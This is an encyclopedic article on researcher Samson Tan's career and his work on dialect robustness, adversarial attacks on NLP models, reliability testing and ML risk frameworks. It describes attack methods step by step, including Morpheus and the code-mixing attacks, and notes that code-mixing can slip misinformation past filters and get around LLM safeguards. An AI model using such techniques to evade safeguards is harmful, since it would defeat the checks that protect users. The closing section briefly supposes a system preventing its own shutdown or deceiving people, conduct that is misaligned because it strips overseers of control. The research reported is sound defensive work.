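# Samson Tan: career and research on language variation, reliability testing and AI risk

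## Career, supervisors and collaborators

Samson Tan is a Singaporean computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that take in or produce human language. He did his doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS) from 2019 to 2022 while working at Salesforce, an American business-software company, then joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, as an applied scientist. In most of his papers, he studies whether a language system keeps working when people write in ways not found in its training data, and how developers can check this before release.

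His work bears on AI safety and governance mainly through testing. In a 2021 interview with NUS Computing, the university's computing school, Tan said that rigorous tests help engineers catch faults before release and that having such tests "opens the door to enforceable standards and regulations". The failures he studies are mostly everyday ones, such as a chatbot that misreads a customer or a translation that comes out wrong. They affect some people more than others because they depend on how a person speaks or writes. Tan calls this linguistic discrimination, and he told the school that research on bias in NLP had concentrated on gender and race and largely overlooked it.

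### One altered sentence

In Tan's first NLP paper, *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020), Tan, Joty and colleagues gave a question-answering model a passage and the question "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" The model answered "2018". They then changed the forms of three words, making the question "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model found no answer in the same passage.

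Most people would still understand the altered question, which differs only in inflection, the form of a word that marks tense, number or the like. A small change like this, made to see whether the system's output changes, is called a perturbation. The altered question is also an adversarial example, because the researchers' program tried the possible forms of each word and kept the ones that lowered this particular model's performance the most. Random changes to the same words would also be perturbations, but many of them would not affect the answer.

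Robustness is how well a system keeps working on inputs unlike its training data. The example matters in practice because many people who learned English as a second language vary their word endings in roughly this way, as do speakers of some dialects. Tan and colleagues cite figures that put second-language speakers at two-thirds of the world's English speakers, or more than 700 million people. The example shows that a plausible question can make the model fail, but it gives little evidence of how often real users would write that exact question. The same caution applies to any result from a search for the worst case.

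Developers first train a model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, on a large amount of general text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as pairs of questions and answers. Tan and his co-authors fine-tuned their models again on perturbed sentences, a form of adversarial training, so that the models learned to handle such sentences.

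### The industrial doctorate

Tan did his undergraduate degree at NUS and stayed there for his doctorate. In a 2021 profile, the NUS Graduate School's *Tan, Min Rong Samson*, he said he stayed because he knew the faculty, wanted to keep attending classes and events of the university's scholars programme, thought NUS's graduate courses were better than those of other local universities, and was keen on the doctoral scheme that NUS ran with Salesforce. He found his subject in a class on language variation that he sat in on at the start of the doctorate. He told NUS Computing that it matched his experience of Singapore, where people switch between varieties of English all day and a sentence like "I go and jalan-jalan" (Malay for going out for a walk) is unremarkable. He was surprised that NLP researchers had paid so little attention to variation within English.

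Tan started in August 2019. Salesforce had opened an AI research centre in Singapore that March, its first outside Palo Alto, and planned to train up to 100 postgraduates over three years. According to EDB's *New Salesforce AI research centre to train 100 postgraduate students* (2019), the training was to begin in August with students from NUS, Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and Singapore Management University (SMU), which puts Tan in the first intake.

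The Economic Development Board (EDB), the government agency that promotes investment in Singapore, runs the Industrial Postgraduate Programme under which Tan studied. A student on the programme is both a full-time employee of a company and a full-time research student at a university. The rules described here are the current ones, from NUS Computing's *Industrial PhD Programme*, and may differ in detail from those of 2019. The company and the university choose the research project together. The student does at least half of the project work on the company's premises and has one supervisor from the company and one from the university. EDB and the company share the cost of tuition and salary, and the company pays for expenses such as equipment and conference travel. The company must also have a research job in view for the student afterwards, but the student is not contractually bound to take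 it.

SMU advertised its own Salesforce scheme for the same August 2019 intake at S$5,000 a month for four years, which is probably the nearest public guide to what Tan earned. More recently, NTU's *Industrial Postgraduate Programme (IPP)* listed an allowance of S$4,000 a month, up to a total of S$192,000 per doctoral student, and a minimum basic salary of S$4,500.

Tan says the subject of his research was his own, but Salesforce had considerable influence on where he applied it. The company sells chatbots and other customer-service software, and two of the joint projects he worked on tested Salesforce products. Salesforce also publishes code from his doctorate, including the three repositories pinned to the top of his GitHub profile. Tan was studying the failings of language systems while being paid by a firm that sells them, which raises an obvious concern about conflict of interest. This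 concern hardly applies to the main attack papers, which targeted public research models such as BERT. The Robustness Gym project did test a Salesforce model, and the team published the faults it found.

### Supervisors and co-authors

Min-Yen Kan supervised Tan at NUS. Kan leads the Web IR NLP Group and lists his interests as digital libraries, information retrieval and NLP. He co-authored most of the papers from Tan's doctorate and continued to publish with Tan afterwards.

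Shafiq Joty, Tan's company supervisor, was both a researcher at Salesforce and an assistant professor at NTU during Tan's doctorate, and later moved to Salesforce full-time. AI Singapore's profile of Joty, *Helping Machines to Understand Human Language Better*, describes his work on sentence parsing and on machine translation for languages with little training data, such as Malay and Tamil. It also mentions his newer interest in keeping NLP systems from discriminating by gender, race or speaker. Tan's attacks on translation systems and multilingual models draw on both areas of Joty's work. Tan and Joty wrote the paper on code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one sentence or conversation, without other co-authors.

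Two other researchers each co-wrote one paper with Tan in 2020. Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, worked on *It's Morphin' Time!*, which introduced the Morpheus attack. He had earlier helped to create GloVe, a method of representing words as lists of numbers, and one of the systems that Morpheus attacked was based on it. Lav Varshney, an information theorist, worked on BITE, an encoding method that separates a word's base form from its inflection.

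For the 2021 paper on reliability testing, Tan worked with people from outside computer science. Kathy Baxter worked on AI ethics at Salesforce, Araz Taeihagh is a professor of public policy at NUS's Lee Kuan Yew School, and Gregory Bennett contributed expertise in linguistics. Tan told NUS Computing that one reviewer gave the paper the maximum score, nominated it for an award and particularly liked its discussion of policy. Baxter and Taeihagh then wrote a second paper with him, on the risks of machine learning systems. Tan's industrial doctorate probably made it easier to assemble this group, since he belonged to both Salesforce and NUS, from which its members came.

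### Joint projects

Tan also contributed to several larger or more applied projects in these years, with very different shares of the work.

*Robustness Gym* is a software toolkit for testing language models. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, observed that existing tools each handled only some kinds of test, so a developer had to stitch several together. Their toolkit puts four kinds behind one interface:

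- scores on a chosen part of the data, such as very short film reviews
- scores after a general change, such as swapping in synonyms
- adversarial attacks
- separate test sets written for the purpose

In a three-hour trial with Salesforce's sentiment-analysis team, the researchers ran 172 tests and found that performance dropped on 12 of them, by up to 18%. In a questionnaire afterwards, the team said it was very likely to adopt the toolkit, which is encouraging but only reflects one session. A survey in the same paper gives a better idea of the need. Of 3,301 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in September 2020, only 6% came with any information about how they had performed in tests. Tan was fourth of nine authors, and a footnote credits Karan Goel, Nazneen Rajani and Jesse Vig with significant contributions.

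He had a more central part in *NL-Augmenter*, as one of 16 organisers. Dhole, Gangal and colleagues (2021) invited researchers to submit short programs that alter text, and offered co-authorship in return. More than a hundred people took part, producing a public collection of 117 transformations, which change a sentence, and 23 filters, which pick out sentences with some property. To justify this approach, Dhole and colleagues drew on Tan's reliability paper, reasoning that people with different backgrounds know different ways of saying the same thing and no small team will think of them all. At its release, researchers could use the collection to measure a model's average score over altered inputs, but the search for the worst score was left to later work.

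*BotSIM* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) is the most commercial of the projects. It tests a company's chatbot with simulated customers before real customers use it. One component rewords sample requests, another holds the conversations, and a third reports where the bot went wrong and suggests repairs. Salesforce reports that the system generated and ran 4,935 test dialogues on a financial-services bot from Google that came with about 70. This increases coverage, but the figure does not show how many more faults the extra conversations exposed. Salesforce also warns that the rewording model learned from text scraped from the web and may reproduce its biases. The model seems unlikely to produce much Singlish, so a bot could pass these tests and still fail the users Tan is concerned about in other papers.

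Tan and Keng Ji Chow, as joint first authors, extended the same style of testing to models that handle both pictures and text. *TraVLR* (Chow, Tan and Kan, 2021) presents an artificial dataset of four reasoning tasks in which every scene appears both as an image and as a description. Researchers can therefore train a model on one form and test it on the other. A model that represents the scene itself should still do well after this switch. All four models that the researchers tried did well when the medium stayed the same but failed when it changed.

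In the authorship project, *Whodunit?* (2022), Bo Ai, Yuchen Wang, Yugin Tan and Samson Tan fine-tuned a language model to identify who wrote a text. Their method moved the model's internal representations of texts by the same author closer together and those of texts by different authors further apart. This raised accuracy by up to 6.8% over ordinary fine-tuning, on both human-written and machine-written text. The method got better at separating very similar pairs of authors but worse at recognising some others, which the overall score does not show. The researchers reported this as an unsolved fairness problem.

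### Thesis, awards and the move to Amazon

In August 2021 Tan was one of four NUS students to receive the Dean's Graduate Research Excellence Award, a S$1,000 prize for senior doctoral students with significant research achievements. He had received a Research Achievement Award the year before. By the time of the 2021 award, he had presented papers at four leading NLP conferences in two years and was co-chairing a working group in BigScience, an international project to train a large language model in the open.

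Tan completed his doctorate in May 2022 with a thesis titled "Linguistically-Inclusive Natural Language Processing", according to the Web IR NLP Group @ NUS's *Samson Tan*. The title fits the aim he had stated to the NUS Graduate School a year earlier, that systems should understand users regardless of their variety of English or how well they speak it.

Tan then left Salesforce for AWS, where he joined AWS AI Research & Education, the affiliation given on *TraVLR* and on his conference profile, Underline's *Samson Tan*. His research shifted from dialects towards models that write computer code and models that cite their sources. His most frequent senior co-authors there were George Karypis, a computer scientist known for work on dividing large graphs, and Sheng Zha. The bibliography dblp's *Samson Tan* and the ACL Anthology, the NLP field's archive of papers, together list three papers with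 each of them, including two with both. Tan also worked on ReCode, a test of how well code-writing models withstand small changes to their instructions, with a larger AWS team that included neither of them.

In November 2025, Tan still described himself on GitHub as "Applied Scientist @ AWS AI Research & Education", but the profile is undated and he may have written that line much earlier. In September 2026, the newest papers on the Anthology's author page, *Samson Tan*, were from 2024. This is weak evidence that he changed jobs, because gaps of that length are common among researchers in industry.

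## Research on English dialects, second-language English and mixed languages

Three papers from 2020 and 2021 form the core of Tan's doctoral research. Each measures how badly models handle a way of writing that is common among users but rare in training data, then tries to improve their performance. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest.

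### The argument about linguistic discrimination

In the first paper, Tan and colleagues argued that developers build language systems as if everyone wrote fluent Standard English, usually the American kind. This assumption fails for word endings, among other things. A speaker of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) may say "The folks was there", and a speaker of Colloquial Singapore English, or Singlish, may say "He want to see how we talk". Both sentences are normal in their own variety. Tan and colleagues considered dialect speakers and second-language speakers together because Standard English training data contains little language from either group.

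A system can harm such users by failing to understand them or by misunderstanding them. As an example of misunderstanding, the paper cites a man's wrongful arrest after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". This example shows how serious a misunderstanding can be, but it is little evidence about dialects of English because the error was in translating between languages.

The paper's reviewers suggested running a grammar corrector on the text first. Tan and colleagues agreed that this would probably help, but objected that it would double the computing needed for each request, and that an institution short of money might accept worse service for minority users instead of paying for the extra computing.

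### Morpheus

To measure the problem, the team wrote Morpheus, a program that changes the inflections in a sentence until a model fails. It works through the sentence as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into words and labels each word's part of speech.
2. For each noun, verb or adjective, it lists the word's other forms, usually fewer than five. It keeps only forms with the same part of speech, so that "duck" the bird cannot turn into a form of "duck" the verb.
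3. It tries each form in the sentence and records the model's loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets further from the correct answer.
4. It keeps the form that raises the loss most, then moves to the next word with that change in place.
5. It stops once the model's score reaches zero. If that never happens, it tries again from the last word to the first.

In the question about the suspended team, the search changed three words but left "team" unchanged, because it changes a word only when doing so raises the loss. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each word without comparing all possible combinations, so a more thorough search might find sentences that raise the loss further. Testers can run Morpheus with access only to the model's outputs, not its internal workings.

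The team tested question answering on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which have no answer. On answerable questions, the F1 score of SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, fell from 88.52 to 69.47. F1 gives partial credit when a model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Random changes to the same kinds of words lowered the score only to 84.88, so most of the drop came from the search.

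Translation was more fragile. Transformer-big, an English-to-French system, fell 52%, from 43.16 to 20.57, on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The paper gives the fall as 56.25%, which does not match its scores. Here random changes alone lowered the score to 30.41, more than half of the total loss. The random result is better evidence of an everyday problem, although a real learner would rarely vary as many endings as the random test did. In one case, after two endings were changed, the system translated a sentence about Israeli warplanes in Syria as one about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

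Models also did worse when they had been trained to say that some questions had no answer. BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 29% of its score on answerable questions, while BERT trained on an older version, in which every question had an answer, lost only 11% on the same questions. The ability to decline is useful in a real product, but here it led the model to decline questions it could have answered.

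To check whether people would really write these sentences, the team took 130 of the most damaging examples from each dataset and had three crowd workers rate each one. In about 95% of the ratings, workers thought a human could have written the sentence, and in about 92% they thought it was at least somewhat likely to have kept its original meaning. Native speakers of American English were stricter, and in up to 14% of their ratings they thought no human would write the sentence. The team deliberately listed second-language speakers and beginners as possible writers on the rating form, which probably made the raters more lenient.

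To repair the models, the team counted how often each kind of ending appeared in the successful attacks. They then made four copies of each training sentence, with endings altered at random in those proportions, and fine-tuned the models for one pass through the data. SpanBERT then scored 82.76 against a new attack and lost less than two points on unaltered questions. Transformer-big recovered to 31.43 but lost about three points on unaltered Standard English sentences.

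Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus searches for word endings that make a particular model fail, rather than reproducing the errors of real learners. They also acknowledge that the repair does not fix the underlying problem, because developers would have to repeat it for every specialised dataset they use to train a model.

### BITE

In *Mind Your Inflections!*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) looked for a more fundamental fix in tokenization, the step that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before it enters the model. Ordinary tokenizers choose these pieces by how often strings of letters occur. As a result, "take" and "took" usually become unrelated entries, and the model has to learn from examples that they are forms of the same verb.

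Their method, Base-InflecTion Encoding (BITE), runs before the ordinary tokenizer. It reduces each noun, verb and adjective to its base form and adds the grammatical information back as a separate symbol. "Took" becomes "take" followed by VBD, a standard label for the past tense. If a writer uses an unexpected form of the verb, the symbol changes but "take" stays the same.

The team tested BITE on MultiNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. With BITE, BERT's accuracy under attack from Morpheus rose from 58.70% to 76.11%. Its accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly, from 83.44% to 83.01%.

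Adversarial fine-tuning, the fix from the Morpheus paper, still did better in some cases. The table compares the two methods after one extra epoch of training with each, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Adversarial fine-tuning: unaltered text | Adversarial fine-tuning: under attack | BITE: unaltered text | BITE: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable questions | 79.07 | 72.21 | 75.46 | 72.56 |
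| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 74.45 | 68.23 | 73.69 | 70.66 |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 83.86 | 83.87 | 82.21 | 81.05 |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 83.86 | 75.77 | 83.36 | 81.04 |

Adversarial fine-tuning outperformed BITE on unaltered text in every comparison, but under attack it did so only on the MultiNLI texts that resembled the training data. BITE's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar kinds of text, which matters more for a product whose users may write about anything. The score of 83.87 under attack looks odd because it is slightly higher than the same model's score without an attack, and a search for the worst case would not be expected to raise the score.

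In another experiment, the team replaced all the grammar symbols with a single dummy symbol. MultiNLI accuracy under attack rose further, to 80.17%, but English-to-German translation of ordinary text got worse, from 29.61 to 28.14 BLEU. Ignoring word endings can make a model resistant to unusual ones, but it also removes information that translation needs, such as tense.

The dialect experiments used real language from interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005 and from 2.2 million lines of a Singaporean technology forum. Few task datasets existed in either dialect, so the team measured pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at guessing words hidden from it. BERT with BITE had 50–65% of the ordinary model's pseudo-perplexity without any training on the dialects. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since a model that predicts Singlish better may still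 answer Singlish questions badly. Part of the improvement may also come from the measure itself, because the average includes BITE's grammar symbols, which are probably easier to guess than words.

BITE also depends on a program that labels parts of speech, and that program can mislabel words in the sentences BITE is meant to handle. In "it could turns out even better", the program labelled "turns" as a noun in its base form, so BITE left the word whole.

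### Mixed languages

Many people in Singapore and elsewhere mix languages within a sentence, but the standard tests of multilingual models kept each example in one language. A model could therefore do well in both English and Hindi and still fail on a sentence that mixed them. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty (2021) built two attacks to test for this failure.

PolyGloss replaces single words with translations from bilingual dictionaries. It can check each possible translation against a translation of the whole sentence, which helps remove wrong senses of words with several meanings. Bumblebee replaces phrases by translating the whole sentence into several languages, matching the words of each translation to the English ones, and swapping in the matching phrases. It also blocks some swaps that would break up the word order. Both programs then search for the mixture that raises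 the model's loss most.

In one example, the first sentence was "We didn't know where they were going". Bumblebee changed the second to "We didn't know where les gens allaient", which ends with the French for "the people were going". The model had correctly judged that the second sentence followed from the first, but no longer did so after the change.

The main test was XNLI, which sets the same task as MultiNLI in 15 languages. Bumblebee lowered the accuracy of XLM-R-large, then a leading multilingual model, from 79.85% to 8.18%. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. Accuracy fell below that because Bumblebee searched many languages for a mixture that made the model fail, and almost always found one. When the languages were mixed at random, the model still scored 75.04%, which is probably closer to the accuracy ordinary users would have seen.

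A more realistic attack used only English and Hindi. XLM-R-large scored 61.35% when the Hindi words were in their own script and 41.97% when they were in Latin letters. People who mix the two languages often type everything in Latin letters, so the lower score is more worrying for a real product than the headline figure.

Tan and Joty's repair, code-mixed adversarial training, fine-tunes a model on sentences with randomly chosen phrases from other languages. It picks languages according to how often they appeared in successful attacks, and it takes no more training steps than ordinary fine-tuning. They tried it on the smaller XLM-R-base:

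| XNLI test | Training on English only | Training on full translations | Code-mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sentences | 74.06 | 77.25 | 77.10 |
| The two sentences in different languages | 66.09 | 72.01 | 75.46 |
| New attack with English and Swahili | 38.54 | 50.53 | 58.58 |
| New attack with English and Filipino, which was not in the training | 36.96 | 44.37 | 49.14 |
| New attack with all 15 languages | 3.53 | 7.04 | 12.63 |

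The training helped most where the mixing was moderate and did little against the full attack. The second row suggests that it worked because models trained in the usual way rely partly on matching identical words in the two sentences, a shortcut they lose when the languages differ. The Filipino result suggests that the benefit extends beyond the languages used in training.

The attacks only imitate code-mixing, as Tan and Joty did not learn the patterns from real speakers. The word matching sometimes made mistakes, such as pairing "the" with a Chinese possessive marker. Tan and Joty warned that people could use the attacks to get misinformation past automatic filters, and that governments could use the training method to strengthen censorship of people who mix languages to avoid it.

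### Why some changes do more damage

None of the three papers explained why a model handles one kind of change but fails on another. Tan and Kan took up this question with Zhang and Pan in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021), which proposed that a perturbation hurts a model more if the model easily learns to recognise it.

To test this, they gave each text one of two labels at random. They then perturbed some of the texts with one label, for example by adding typing errors, and trained a model to predict the labels. Because the labels were random, the perturbation was the only clue to them. If the model did much better on perturbed test texts than on the same texts without the perturbation, it had learned to recognise the change. The researchers varied the share of texts they perturbed from 0.1% to 100% to see how few examples a model needed.

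They did this for four models, eight perturbations and three datasets. They also measured how much accuracy each model lost on a perturbation it had not been trained on. The easier a perturbation was to learn, the more accuracy the model lost, with correlations between -0.64 and -0.82. Adding perturbed examples to the training data also helped most with the perturbations that were easier to learn. "Leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, was the easiest to learn on average. The researchers suggest that it strongly disrupts tokenization, which fits the reasoning behind BITE.

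This gives developers some guidance on where extra training data will help. The study's authors say it does not establish that learnability causes the damage. Heavy changes to a text may be both easier to notice and more harmful. The eight perturbations were also mostly typing noise, with no inflections or code-mixing, so the result may not apply to the language varieties in Tan's other papers.

### Dialects and mixed languages in newer models

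Large language models now do far better on the underlying tasks, but they still do worse when the same question is written in a dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each in both Standard American English and AAVE. All eight did worse in AAVE, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% correctly in Standard American English and 88.0% in AAVE when it reasoned step by step, compared with 63.3% and 59.6% when it did not. Reasoning therefore raised both scores but left most of the gap.

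Yang's results also bear on BITE. If tokenizers caused the accuracy gap, feeding models single letters instead of word pieces should shrink it. When Yang tried this on nine smaller open models, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. Changing the tokenization of an already trained model is evidently not enough. This does not test BITE directly, though, because Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the new encoding and Yang did no training.

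In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) rewrote test questions in Singlish and in many other ways, with about 100 examples for each combination of task and change. They counted how often a model's answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On questions about whom a pronoun refers to, GPT-5 clearly improved on the older GPT-4o, with Singlish changing 2.9% of its answers compared with 24.5%. On mathematics problems, the figures were 1% for GPT-5 and 2% for GPT-4o.

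The models were less consistent at following instructions. Singlish changed GPT-5's results on 11% of these items and the other four models' results on 12% to 15%. However, small punctuation changes also affected 8.1% of GPT-5's results, so much of the inconsistency probably has little to do with dialect. Increasing model size helped more with misspellings than with Singlish. From the smallest to the largest of three Llama models, the share of mathematics results that changed fell from 10% to 2% for misspellings but only to 6% for Singlish.

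*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions that mixed English with one of 12 other languages, four of which appeared both in their own script and in Latin letters. Scores fell by about 11% on average. GPT-4.1 went from 40.10 to 36.83 F1, a loss of 8%, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B went from 28.30 to 22.23, a loss of 21%. The researchers did not search for the worst mixture, so their results are better compared with XLM-R-large's 6% loss under random mixing in 2021 than with its collapse under Bumblebee. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but these results give no sign that the relative loss from mixing languages has shrunk.

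*Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), also supports Tan and Joty's warning about filters. It lists code-mixing as a way to get around the safeguards of large language models.

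## Reliability tests, machine learning risks and data governance

Tan's attack programs can find sentences on which a model fails, but a school or a regulator has to decide whether a whole product works well enough for the people who will use it. Tan co-wrote two papers on that decision with colleagues from Salesforce and NUS. He also co-wrote two papers with members of BigScience on who should control the data behind large language models and how to test those models for bias.

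### From robustness to reliability

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) compared two definitions in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, both from the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. Robustness is how well a system works "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Reliability is how well it performs specified functions, under specified conditions, for a specified time. They preferred the term "reliability" because NLP researchers tend to call any text unlike the training data "noisy", which makes a Singlish sentence look like a defective input. Testing reliability requires first specifying who the users are and how they write, so if they write Singlish, failing on it counts as a fault in the product.

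Developers usually tested a model on examples that were held back from its training data but resembled it. Researchers also wrote harder examples by hand, but this was expensive (one set of 96,000 questions and answers cost $60,000), and people are bad at guessing what a large model will get wrong. Attack programs find such examples automatically, but many change several things at once, so the sentences can be unnatural and failures are hard to interpret.

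Tan and colleagues therefore limited the attack to one kind of variation, which they call a dimension. The test works like this:

1. The tester takes an example with a known correct output and generates variants that differ only along the chosen dimension, such as grammar.
2. The system processes each variant, and the tester scores the outputs.
3. An average-case test records the mean of these scores. A worst-case test records the lowest.
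4. The tester repeats this for every example and averages the recorded scores.

An average-case test needs data on how often each variant occurs. A worst-case test needs only a list of possible variants, so it is easier to build for a dialect with little recorded text. Morpheus can serve as a worst-case test for word endings. Tan and his co-authors treat the worst-case result as a lower bound on performance for the type of variation tested, but this is only true if the program tries every variant, which Morpheus does not do.

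### DOCTOR and the essay-scoring case

The paper's procedure, DOCTOR, takes its name from the first letters of its six steps:

1. **Define** reliability requirements. Experts and representatives of the affected people choose the dimensions, the way of scoring and the pass mark.
2. **Operationalise** the dimensions. Engineers turn each one into something they can generate, for instance by narrowing "gender" to "gender pronouns".
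3. **Construct** the average-case and worst-case tests.
4. **Test** the system and report the results, for example on its model card, a document that describes a model's training data, intended uses and limits.
5. **Observe** the system after release, through panels of affected people or, for a small team, an online complaint form.
6. **Refine** the requirements and tests in response.

To illustrate the first step, Tan and colleagues imagined that Singapore's education ministry wanted common requirements for software that marks students' essays and short answers. Schools there teach most subjects in English, but many students speak another language at home, and those from higher social classes tend to be more fluent in the prestigious variety of English. A biased marking system could therefore keep poorer students out of the courses they want. Earlier studies had found that software marking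 an essay task in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, gave African American and Indian American men lower scores than human markers did.

The requirements depend on the subject. In a history exam, the software should ignore grammar, answer length, simple vocabulary and the misspelling of unimportant words, as long as the answer is right. In a grammar exam, it should take grammar into account but still ignore spelling. Teachers, linguists and computer scientists would help set these requirements, and student unions or focus groups would represent the students.

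Suppose, with invented numbers, that a history answer deserves 8 out of 10 and a tester writes it in five grammatical variants, which the software scores 8, 8, 7, 6 and 3. Tan and colleagues recommend basing the software's pass mark on the relative gap between the average score, here 6.4, and the worst, here 3. That gap is (6.4 − 3) / 6.4, or 53%. The student who got 3 lost five marks for grammar in a history exam, which the ministry could miss if it looked only at the average. The ministry would also need to set a minimum for the scores themselves, because software that gave all five variants a 3 would have a gap of zero.

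The paper's second imagined case is a filter for violent posts on American social media. Existing filters flagged African American English as toxic unusually often, so the new one should ignore dialect. It should still consider who is speaking when a post contains a reclaimed slur, and flag the slur only if the speaker is outside the group that reclaimed it. This would be difficult to test with altered text alone, because a short post often gives no clue to who wrote it.

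Both cases cover only the first step. The paper does not test the whole procedure on a real product, so it gives no evidence of what DOCTOR would cost or how many faults it would catch.

### Who runs the tests

Tan and colleagues wanted developers, companies and regulators each to have their own tests. Developers would run the most detailed tests, to find and fix weaknesses while building a product. A company red team, which looks for faults in its own firm's systems, would test products against company standards before major releases and after incidents. Regulators would run more general tests when they certified or audited a product. The authors compared the regulators' minimum standards to those for household appliances and wanted stricter ones for riskier uses.

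Regulators would keep their tests hidden so that developers could not tune a product to pass them. They would also treat the product as a black box, giving it text and scoring the output without seeing its code. This avoids the problem of companies' reluctance to share code and allows one test to serve many products. Both ideas make sense for a pass-or-fail check, but secrecy might be hard to maintain because a company that fails will want to see the examples and could then train on them.

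No standards or certification schemes of this kind existed in 2021. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that evaluates students' learning as high-risk and requires an assessment before it is sold. But the Act lets providers assess their own software, which falls short of the independent testing that Tan and his co-authors wanted.

The authors themselves questioned whether anyone could guarantee that computer-generated "African American English" is something its speakers would actually write. If it is not, a product could fail on sentences nobody uses or pass without being ready for real speakers. They also thought that experts could list the possible dimensions fairly easily, but that deciding which ones matter most is a question of values and power. They proposed a code of ethics and proper representation for everyone affected. This does not settle who decides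 when, for example, the ministry and the students disagree.

### The risks of a system and the harms that follow

DOCTOR tests for problems that someone has already thought of. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) proposes the Machine Learning System Risk framework (MLSR) to help people identify them. Older lists of software risks mostly covered dangers to the company making the software, and in one list of 64 risks, only two concerned the users. Tan and his colleagues also found the proposed laws of the time too vague. The draft AI Act listed high-risk uses without giving criteria for choosing them, and neither it nor two American bills explained how to assess systems of medium or lower risk.

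MLSR has nine first-order risks, which come from the choices people make in planning and building a system.

| First-order risk | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The intended use is itself dangerous or has serious consequences | Inaccurate essay marking in a national exam, compared with ungraded homework |
| Misapplication | People use a sound system in a way its makers did not intend | A driver leaves the seat of a partly self-driving car |
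| Algorithm | The model or training method does not suit the job | A court cannot get an explanation of a neural network's decision |
| Training and validation data | The data do not match the people or place the system will serve | A car trained in Sweden meets kangaroos in Australia |
| Robustness | The system cannot handle unusual or faulty inputs | A telephone voice system fails second-language speakers |
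| Design | The team turns the problem into the wrong task | An essay marker rewards long words over relevance |
| Implementation | The code, or outside code it relies on, has bugs | A bug in free software affects a car's vision system |
| Control | People cannot stop or override the system in time | An autonomous weapon targets a civilian |
| Emergent behaviour | The system develops new behaviour after release | Microsoft's Tay chatbot picked up racist language from Twitter users within a day |

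The seven second-order risks are harms that result from the system's interaction with the outside world. Safety risk covers physical and psychological injury, including to workers who label violent images for training. Discrimination risk covers stereotypes and worse service for some groups. Security risk covers deliberate attacks and theft of the model, and privacy risk includes the recovery of personal data from a trained model. Environmental risk includes electricity use and overfishing after a system sets the wrong quota. Organisational risk is loss of money or reputation. Other ethical risks include manipulation and the exploitation of personal data for advertising.

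The paper illustrates control risk with a property company whose software bought houses to resell. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the software's price forecasts went wrong, but it was still able to buy. It bought over 6,000 houses, and the company lost more than $420 million. In MLSR's terms, the model's inability to cope with an unusual market was a robustness risk, the software's ability to keep buying was a control risk, and the loss was an organisational harm. A competitor that kept people supervising its purchases was relatively unharmed. This fits the paper's explanation, although two companies can differ in many other ways. The example is an odd choice for a framework meant to look beyond harm to the company.

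Tan and colleagues conclude that dealing with first-order risks "will naturally mitigate" second-order ones. This is plausible for the house-buying software, since stopping it earlier would have limited the loss, but much less so for systems that do what their owners want. Tan and colleagues themselves mention companies that encourage outrageous content because it keeps people engaged. With better data and fewer bugs, these companies' systems would probably spread such content more effectively.

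Application risk is a partial answer to this objection. The authors ask whether a use gives an organisation more power over people, and whether those people can opt out. Dealing with the risk could therefore mean not building the system. But this is a choice for managers or lawmakers, and a company that profits from the harm has little reason to make it. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. For instance, adversarial training makes a model more robust but uses more computing power, which adds to its environmental impact.

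MLSR is a checklist, and Tan and his coauthors left it to later work to estimate how likely or severe each risk is. A team can use it to notice that a chatbot may work poorly for dialect speakers, but not to decide whether that matters more than a privacy problem.

### Shutdown, autonomy and AI safety

Of the topics in the two papers, control risk is the closest to AI safety in the sense of keeping powerful systems under human control. Tan and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person carries out each action, systems that act under a person's supervision, and fully autonomous systems. They argue that a supervisor needs to notice problems quickly, have a fast connection to the system and be able to take over easily. In high-stakes uses, they say, the supervisor should also have training and perhaps a certificate. They add that supervision can make it harder to tell whether the person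 or the machine was responsible at a given moment, so badly designed supervision may increase the risk.

These are mostly problems of engineering and human attention. The paper does not consider a system that tries to prevent its own shutdown. Its category of emergent behaviour covers only what a system learns after release or what arises when systems interact, such as many self-driving cars on one road. A model that learned during its original training to deceive people would have to count as an algorithm or data risk, and the paper does not discuss such a case under either heading.

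Tan and colleagues excluded raw language models, meaning those not yet built into a product for a particular task, from DOCTOR because it was unclear how to score them. They expected regulators to certify finished systems, such as one that answers customers' questions. This approach was reasonable in 2021, but it works less well for today's general assistants. People use the same assistant for homework, medical questions and programming, so there is no single specified function to test.

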